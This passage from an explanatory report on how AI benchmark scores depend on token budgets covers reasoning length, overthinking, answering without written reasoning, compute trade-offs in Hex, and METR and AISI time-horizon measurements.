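slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counts as flat if the second half of the token budget adds less than about 0.3 points. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this is a slope of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million, the slope is 0.7 and the curve counts as flat. If it scores 60.4% at 10 million instead, the slope is 1.3 and the curve counts as still rising.

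The number of attempts is small for such a fine distinction. A benchmark with 100 tasks has 500 attempts per model in each version, so two attempts that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough for its curve to count as "still rising". On FrontierMath, which has 60, one is enough.

By this definition, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models leveled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six leveled off before 16,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

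Models can plateau at very different levels of progress. On The Last Ones, both the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, leveled off, but Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of it. A curve can also flatten because the attempts have stopped. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended in repeated answers. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens, which fits with its curves still rising at the token cap. The attempts that ran out of tokens are the most likely to include failures caused by the limited budget.

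### New tasks, steadier success or fewer tokens?

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that the older one never could, or because it solves the same tasks more consistently. It can also reach the same answers with fewer tokens, which raises its score at small budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measure these as three quantities:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which rules out a single lucky success.
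- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, counting only tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach.

Suppose an older model solves task A in all five attempts, task B in two and task C in none, while a newer model solves them in five, four and two. Reach rises from two tasks to three. On task B, the success rate doubles from 40% to 80%, but overall reliability rises only from 70% to 73%, because the newer model's average includes the difficult task C. Efficiency comparisons have the same problem, since newly solved tasks tend to need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency analysis using only tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern held.

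Between generations, reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five main ones and the capture-the-flag tasks), most on FrontierMath and capture the flag. Reliability increased on all but HealthBench, and newer models needed fewer tokens on all but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The balance among these gains may have changed with later models. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

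Measured reach depends partly on reliability. A task that a model solves 20% of the time has a 26% chance of counting as within reach after five attempts. If the model's success rate on that task rises to 50%, the chance rises to 81%. Measured reach can therefore rise a lot without any task going from impossible to possible.

McFadyen and colleagues also report that the tasks newer models unlocked were mostly harder ones. This follows partly from their measure of difficulty, which is how often the models in the study solved a task.

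### One long attempt against ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same recorded attempts to compare one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten that could each use a tenth of it, scored by pass@10. The table shows the average over the six models at each benchmark's cap, and the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten overtake one at |
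|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where models answered questions without tools, since a new attempt there repeats little work and may lead to a different idea. On the other three, the model works in a software environment and has to start that work over with each attempt. Ten attempts beat one on FrontierMath only when each had nearly a million tokens, and even then by just 2.8 points, or a third of one problem.

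Both sides of the comparison had the same token allowance, but they probably used different amounts of compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than 5% of attempts ran out of tokens. A single attempt that got stuck repeating itself left most of its 5 million tokens unused, while ten fresh attempts could use more of them. Some of the rise from 0.417 to 0.606 may come from using more compute rather than dividing it better. For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues counted any graded score above the overall median as a success, so 0.784 does not mean that 78% of the medical answers were good.

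On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their compute across several attempts, though six models are too few to establish the trend on any one benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more out of a long attempt, for example by noticing a mistake and changing course, so they need a fresh start less. Another likely reason is that a model that already solves most tasks in one attempt has less left to gain.

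All of the main results come from one agent program, and a different one could change them considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an extreme example from a test where models must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with a program that let it keep notes, and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. That 37-point gain is larger than any that McFadyen and colleagues got from increasing the budget.

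### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A success curve that credits the best answer so far can't fall, so it doesn't show when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by scoring only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models kept their correct answers and the scores didn't change.

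The same thing can happen inside a single chain of reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer from what they had written so far. If a model reached the right answer and still had it at the end, the extra steps were merely wasteful. If it reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one, the researchers called this harmful overthinking. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the model VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% with no reasoning and 73.0% with its usual reasoning, but would have scored 84.9% if stopped at its first correct answer.

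Nobody can stop at the first correct point without already knowing the answer, so 84.9% is an upper limit on what a stopping rule could achieve. It also includes luck, since a model that wavers between answers gets credit if it reaches the right one at any point. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where a lucky guess is easier. Simply ending the reasoning earlier saved tokens but did not prevent the harm. Most of the models were small, open vision-language models, though Caldarella and colleagues found the same effect in language-only models.

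The evidence that accuracy falls at large budgets is weaker than it first appears. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it going. The better model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop is about half a problem, so it is safer to say that accuracy leveled off.

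Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 12,000 tokens on, the model made 79 changes from a right answer to a wrong one and 24 from wrong to right. These counts can't be right as described, because they imply a net loss of 55 correct answers when the model had only about 33 to lose. The individual examples are more convincing. In one, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, decided that it might have counted some twice, and changed its answer to 198. In 54 of 80 such changes that they read, a model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. Adding "Wait" may have encouraged this.

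The best reasoning budget depended on difficulty in a set of 500 problems with five difficulty levels. Accuracy peaked at around 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and 7,500 on the hardest. A tester who forces a model to reason for the same length at every level may therefore lower its scores on the easiest problems while still giving it too few tokens for the hardest.

Longer reasoning can make models less accurate when a question contains tempting but irrelevant material. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple counting questions with up to five distracting statements about probabilities added. For example, a model was told that it had an apple and an orange and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as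 it reasoned for longer. While reasoning, it often identified the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop on ordinary arithmetic problems.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked models for more or less reasoning, so a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the extra reasoning caused harm. Opus 4's accuracy dropped in this test. Second, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such fall when they asked for longer reasoning. Its longest answers may have been long because the model was already confused. On logic-grid puzzles, o3-mini's longer answers to the same puzzle were worse than its shorter ones, but it did better at higher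 effort settings, so comparing answers only by length would have led to the wrong conclusion about effort.

Much of the evidence leaves cause and effect unclear in the same way. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines, and that wrong answers are often longer than right ones. This may be only because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, which may also explain o1-preview's longer reasoning on the ZebraLogic puzzles it failed.

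The harm may also depend on the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models with stray instructions hidden in reference text. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters perform worse, but partly helped larger models. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, but Anthropic warns that higher effort settings on Claude Opus 5 can lower performance, which suggests that the problem remains.

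### Answers without written reasoning

At the low-compute end of the curve, some tests require the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning. They provide a baseline for measuring any gain from reasoning.

*nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) has 76 difficulty levels drawn from 19 kinds of problem, most of them generated. Any answer that comes with written reasoning counts as wrong, even if it is correct. *The NCRI domains* describes one family of problems, in which the model starts with a number and applies a list of rules. Starting from 12, for instance, "if it is bigger than 10, subtract 9; otherwise double it" gives 3, and "if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5" then gives 8. The easiest level has two or three such steps and the hardest has twelve. Each step needs the previous result, so the model has to keep track of the number without writing it down.

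The index uses the Rasch model with an allowance for guessing. For a rung with difficulty b and a chance c of guessing correctly, a model with ability θ succeeds with probability

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If c is 0.1 and the model's ability equals the rung's difficulty, the probability of solving it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Nanda sets the score at 100 for a model whose ability matches the average difficulty of the 64 core rungs. Each additional 10 points doubles the odds of solving a problem, lucky guesses aside.

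Scores without written reasoning rose sharply in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares two OpenAI models on 37 benchmarks, with these results on a few of them, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
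| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Scores improved much less on puzzles such as Sudoku, which normally require trying a value and undoing it if it fails. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Under these conditions, Astra's is roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That estimate is uncertain because the suite had too few long tasks. To get it, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without this assumption, the fitted value was 2.5 hours.

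A model can use more or less compute even when it answers without written reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers included the numbers from 1 to 500 with each question. Although the numbers were unrelated to the problems, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, presumably because the model could do some useful computation while processing them. The gain on graduate-level science questions was under 4 points, and the score on one other benchmark fell with as few as ten extra numbers.

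A model's design also affects how much computation it does per token. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, so it can pass its input through the same layers several times before producing a token. A looped model can therefore carry out more steps in sequence without writing them down, and a token count does not include this work. Part of Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 at zero written tokens may come from this extra computation.

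## How can difficulty and budget be raised together?

A tester who wants to raise difficulty and compute together needs a rule for how much more compute a harder problem should get. In an early proposal, *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that starts with trivial tasks and almost no time. The tasks get harder as the subject succeeds, and the subject gets more time for each one.

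### A test that adapts to the subject

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted one test for people, animals and machines of any speed. Nobody can choose in advance a difficulty or time limit that suits such a range of subjects. They call their design an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

Each task is a small artificial environment in which the subject repeatedly makes an observation, acts and receives a reward between −1 and 1. In one example, a white ball and a black ball sit in two of three cells, and each cell has a button. Pressing the button of the cell with the white ball earns 1, the one with the black ball −1 and the empty one 0. Pressing buttons at random earns 0 on average, and the test uses only environments in which random actions do so.

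The difficulty index builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. However, no program can calculate this quantity in general, and it ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. A variant called Kt, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the running time:

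Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps it runs).

Suppose one program for a sequence is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, while another is 25 bits long and takes 8 steps. The first scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the second 25 + 3 = 28, so Kt is 28 if no other program does better. Adding one bit to a program raises its score as much as doubling its running time. Length and time are weighted this way because running all 2^L programs of length L for t steps each takes 2^L × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ t. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find the program by brute force.

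Hernández-Orallo used Kt to grade letter series in an earlier test. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a Kt of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g), which interleaves two simpler series, has a Kt of 12. People's scores on that test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

For the anytime test, the index is the program length of the environment plus the logarithm of its longest response time. This measures the work of running the environment, so an environment with a high index can still be easy to do well in. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of an environment that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats itself forever. Its program is long, but a subject with a good memory would find it easy.

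The test begins at complexity 1 with a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, it applies two updates:

- new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)
- new time limit = old time limit × 1.5

A subject that earns an average reward of 0.6 at complexity 10 moves up to 13, and one that earns −0.6 moves down to 7. The time limit grows regardless of how the subject performs. It reaches about a second after 34 rounds and two minutes after 46, so a slow subject soon has time to act. Because the limits form a geometric series, the latest environment always takes up about a third of total testing time.

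Tying the change in complexity to the size of the reward discourages cheating. If complexity moved up or down by a fixed step, a subject could get a reward of nearly 1 on an easy task, do very slightly worse than random on the next to get an easy task again, and average about 0.5 without attempting anything difficult. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the complexity by half, and it takes a reward of −0.67 to bring it back down. The cycle then averages 0.17, which is much lower but still better than random play.

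The final score is the average reward, not the complexity reached. This is a questionable choice for an adaptive test, because the tasks get harder until the rewards shrink, so a strong subject and a weaker one may both end up with modest averages. But scoring by the complexity reached would also be misleading. The test never repeats an environment, so a fast subject that acts at random uses up the easy ones and moves on to harder ones while earning nothing.

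Hernández-Orallo and Dowe included time partly because a definition of intelligence without it would have to count exhaustive search as intelligent. Their paper describes the design and the results they would expect from a few kinds of subject, but it reports no measurements. Finding out how much compute a harder problem needs requires varying both difficulty and compute and recording the results.

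### Hex on boards of seven sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) raised difficulty and budget together using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The rules are the same at every board size, so the game can be made harder just by enlarging the board. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

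The players were versions of AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network learns to imitate the stronger moves the search finds. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and training lengths, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games. All of the snapshots searched 64 positions per move, so compute here means training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

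Elo ratings, which chess players also use, measure playing strength. A player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The ratings only compare players with each other, but Jones could give them a fixed zero point because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Perfect play is rated zero, so any weaker player has a negative rating.

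For each board, Jones took the best rating reached at each level of compute and fitted one formula to all seven boards:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400.

The rating can't rise above zero or fall below the rating of random play, for which Jones fitted a separate line. The table shows the ratings the formulas give for three of the boards.

| Board | 10^12 operations | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
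|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | −430 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7×7 | −1,290 | −780 | −270 | 0 | 0 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 (random play) | −1,640 | −1,130 | −620 | −110 |

This is a filled-in grid of difficulty and compute, with the same three regions as the invented grid with three rungs. In the middle region, where compute makes a difference, adding a row and column to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and a sevenfold increase in compute restores it. A tester who made that change and only doubled the compute would see the rating fall by about 280 points. With ten times the compute, it would rise by 80. The training method would be the same in both cases, and the results would differ only because the tester increased compute by different amounts.

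Sevenfold growth per step is exponential but far slower than the growth in possible positions. Going from an 8×8 board to a 9×9 one adds 17 cells. Each can be empty or hold either player's piece, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million.

When Jones fitted the formula only to boards up to a certain size, it also gave good estimates for larger boards, and the error shrank exponentially as he included more small boards in the fit. Playing strength changed smoothly with compute and board size, with no sudden jump that might indicate a new insight. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to learn about problems that need a lot of compute from ones that need little. But it comes from one game with very simple rules, on boards small enough for a program to play perfectly, and Jones asks whether other games would behave the same way.

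Another figure in the paper is less certain. Jones writes that the compute needed to improve on random play at all quadruples with each step up in board size, but the published coefficients imply that it only about doubles.

Jones also notes that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, as it would if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Skill at Hex would then resemble a lottery over strategies. The match isn't exact, because such a lottery gives 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and the measured slope is about 500. Jones regards the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

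### How much inference is worth ten times the training?

The Hex experiment also shows how search during play can replace training. On the 9×9 board, Jones let trained snapshots search between 1 and 512 positions per move. More search made them stronger, slowly at first, then steeply, until their strength levelled off. With ten times as much training compute, a snapshot needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength.

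Training can replace search only over a limited range, because a player must search at least one position. Going from 512 positions to one is a little over two fifteenfold reductions, so training could replace search for only about two tenfold increases. Within that range, the two results give a rough estimate of how much more inference compute a harder task needs. If seven times as much training keeps a player's strength constant on the next board, and the 9×9 trade-off between training and search also holds on other boards, then about ten times as much search would have the same effect.

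Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take less compute at inference than in training. His explanation for the result is that search during play has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that, for language models, cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). In the example behind this estimate, the factor was only 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude). To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the factor was about ten.

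A factor of 14 is close to the 15 from Hex, but we shouldn't conclude much from this. Jones trained every network by the same method, whereas Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models in each range of training compute. Those models came from different companies at different times, so better data or methods may account for part of the gap between ranges.

The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because it could already do well on those tasks. Across the tests, the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder problems. In every period Ruiloba Portilla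 examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. A single exchange rate therefore works at best over a middle range, and extra tokens may not make up for less training at the hardest levels.

### How large a problem fits in a budget?

When the cost of a method is known, we can calculate the largest problem that it can solve with a given budget. Suppose that a problem of size n has 2^n candidate answers, and that a model spends 50 tokens on each. Checking them all takes 50 × 2^n tokens, so with a budget of B tokens the largest size is

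n = log₂(B / 50).

A budget of 64,000 tokens covers 1,280 candidates, which is enough for n = 10. Multiplying the budget by ten adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, to n, whatever the starting budget.

Suppose another method solves the same problem in 50n² tokens. The largest size is then √(B / 50), which is about 36 at 64,000 tokens and 113 at 640,000. Ten times the budget multiplies the largest size by about 3.2 instead of adding 3.3 to it.

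Many practical solvers fall between these two. They still search, but they rule out many candidates early, so the work grows more slowly, for example by 30% instead of 100% for each step in size. The table compares all three methods and shows sizes before they are rounded down to whole numbers.

| Cost in tokens | 64,000 | 640,000 | 6.4 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2^n | 10.3 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
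| 50 × 1.3^n | 27.3 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| 50 × n² | 35.8 | 113.1 | 357.8 | 1,131.4 |

With the smallest budget, the improved search reaches a problem size not far below the quadratic method's, and up to about size 24 it uses less compute. The two differ clearly only at larger budgets, so a ladder that stopped at size 25 would not reveal the difference. On a longer ladder, the rate of growth could help distinguish search from a better method.

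The same calculation shows how fast a tester has to raise the budget. Going from size 10 to size 20 multiplies the compute needed by 1,024 for the full search, about 14 for the improved search and 4 for the quadratic method. No budget rule can be neutral between these methods. If the tester quadruples the budget, a model that searches will fail and a model that knows the quadratic method will succeed. If the tester multiplies it by 1,024, both will succeed, and the tester can no longer tell from the score which model had the better method.

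Hex follows the same pattern as the first two rows, with a base of 7, so ten times the training compute allows perfect play on a board about 1.2 sizes larger.

These sizes are upper limits, because they assume that the model corrects any mistakes it makes along the way at no extra cost.

### Human working time as the difficulty index

Nobody can write a formula for how much work it takes to fix a bug in a large program or train a small neural network. For such tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by the time skilled people need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives estimates on that page for public models on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

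METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience, on average, to attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

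probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Horizons at other success rates come from the same curve. If b were 1, for example, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it matters which one a report gives.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

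METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, are a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. This exclusion makes human time a closer measure of the work one person has to do in sequence, which a token count alone doesn't measure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Both figures are now out of date. By March 2026, the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved most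 of the tasks and few of them were very long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't carry over to every kind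 of work that takes people equally long.

Human time does not depend on the models under test and needs no explanation, but it is an uneven index of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. An evaluation with levels at 3, 10 and 30 minutes on METR's scale would have three levels of nearly equal difficulty.

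The human times are also uncertain. METR thinks they are probably too long, since the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the trend could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

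### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

METR sets token limits for its runs and checks that the models had enough tokens. In its early work on time horizons, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately set a low limit instead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes results on a suite of cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit made models from different years comparable, and without it the newest ones succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons. The horizons are for 80% success, so they are shorter than METR's 50% horizons would be for the same results. With this limit, the horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, before two newer models exceeded the trend.

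A fixed limit has an obvious weakness if longer tasks need more tokens, and in July 2026 AISI measured how many more. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, it found the smallest number of tokens with which any model had succeeded and compared this with the human time. In both suites, the tokens rose as a power of the time:

tokens = c × t^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

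With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, and with an exponent of 0.7 it needs five times the tokens. AISI also gives illustrative round numbers of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted exponents imply. Going from a minute to an hour should multiply the tokens by between 18 and 60, but in AISI's round numbers it multiplies them by a thousand.

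A tester can use this relationship to raise the budget along with the difficulty. Suppose that 2 million tokens are enough for one-hour tasks. With an exponent of 1, a 10-hour task should get 20 million tokens and a 100-hour task 200 million. With an exponent of 0.7, the amounts are 10 million and 50 million. The choice of exponent matters most for the longest tasks. If a tester assumed 0.7 when the true exponent was 1, the 100-hour tasks would get a quarter of the tokens they need, and the resulting failures would look like a lack of ability.

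There are reasons to choose the higher exponent and leave some room above it. The fit uses the success that took the fewest tokens by any model, and a typical success takes more. The fit also leaves out tasks that no model solved within its token limit. If some of those were long tasks that only needed more tokens, the true exponent is higher than the fitted one. The data also scattered considerably around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and cybersecurity tasks.

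An exponent near 1 doesn't show that the models are good at avoiding search, because human time measures work rather than the size of the problem. If a puzzle takes a person twice as long with every added piece, and a model also needs twice as many tokens, the exponent is exactly 1 even though both are searching exhaustively.

### Horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI recalculated the time horizons on its cybersecurity suite for different token budgets, counting a success as a failure if it used more tokens than the budget allowed. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

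Raising the budget 20-fold made the horizon six or seven times as long. If tokens were the only obstacle, the fitted power law would predict at least a 20-fold gain, and about 70-fold with an exponent of 0.7. The actual gain was much smaller, so lack of tokens explains only part of the failures on long tasks. The comparison is rough, because the power law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, whereas an 80% horizon requires reliable success.

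The 14-hour figure is also less reliable than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more. AISI had human timings for just a few of those six. One leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, already completed all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. If AISI was still using the same tasks in July, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task, and its exact value depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for how much they lengthen it.

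The budget also affected how fast progress appeared to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. The smaller budget held newer models back more than older ones because newer models made better use of extra tokens. Two groups could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and publish very different doubling times, both correct for their budgets.

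The choice of token limit complicates any claim about how fast AI is improving. A constant limit consistently measures what models can do with a given number of tokens. However, it cuts off the longest tasks first, and as models improve, more of their progress is on those tasks. A limit that grows with the length of the task avoids this problem, but newer models then get more compute in total when they attempt harder work.

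### Rebuilding whole programs

Budgets become very large for the longest tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, models must rebuild existing software from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this benchmark and made progress that previous models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. That budget is 20 times the largest in AISI's time-horizon comparison.

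Rebuilding software suits this kind of test for two reasons. Programs range from a few hundred lines to millions, so there are plenty of harder tasks to add. And since the original exists, a tester can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, however long the rebuilding took. But an existing program's source code may have been in the model's training data, a risk that generated puzzles don't have. If it was, a model that spends a billion tokens on the task would partly be recalling the code.

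## How can a gain in reasoning be told from brute-force search?

A model that uses a billion tokens to rebuild a program may have worked out how the original behaves, or it may have tried one change after another until the outputs matched. Its score would be the same either way. But a model that relies on trial and error will do much worse when a problem has far more possibilities, or when it can't check its attempts.

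### Search comes in degrees

Reasoning and search overlap. A modern 3-SAT solver is a search program, but it can determine whether a random formula with 300 variables is satisfiable after examining a tiny share of the 2^300 possible assignments. A chess player who considers three of thirty possible moves is also searching, and uses skill to choose those three.

Brute force is a matter of degree. If only one of a million candidates is correct, a blind search tries about half a million on average before finding it. A model that finds it after 20 tries has avoided nearly all of that work, while one that needs 400,000 has avoided very little.

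Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, accept search and repeated refinement as legitimate parts of reasoning, but they argue that a score that rises with more compute is hard to interpret. The model may have found a better general rule or corrected a wrong hypothesis, or it may just have had more candidates to choose from.

People disagree about whether it matters if a gain comes from reasoning or brute-force search. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as efficiency. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats a system that blindly tries many options as less intelligent than one that quickly forms a model of its surroundings and plans with it, even if both finish the task.

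The opposite view is that only solving the problem matters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the organizers' remark that AI can now exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them. One of their examples is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Nobody would reject that proof because thousands of failed attempts came before it. Similarly, a company has little reason to care how elegantly a model broke into its network.

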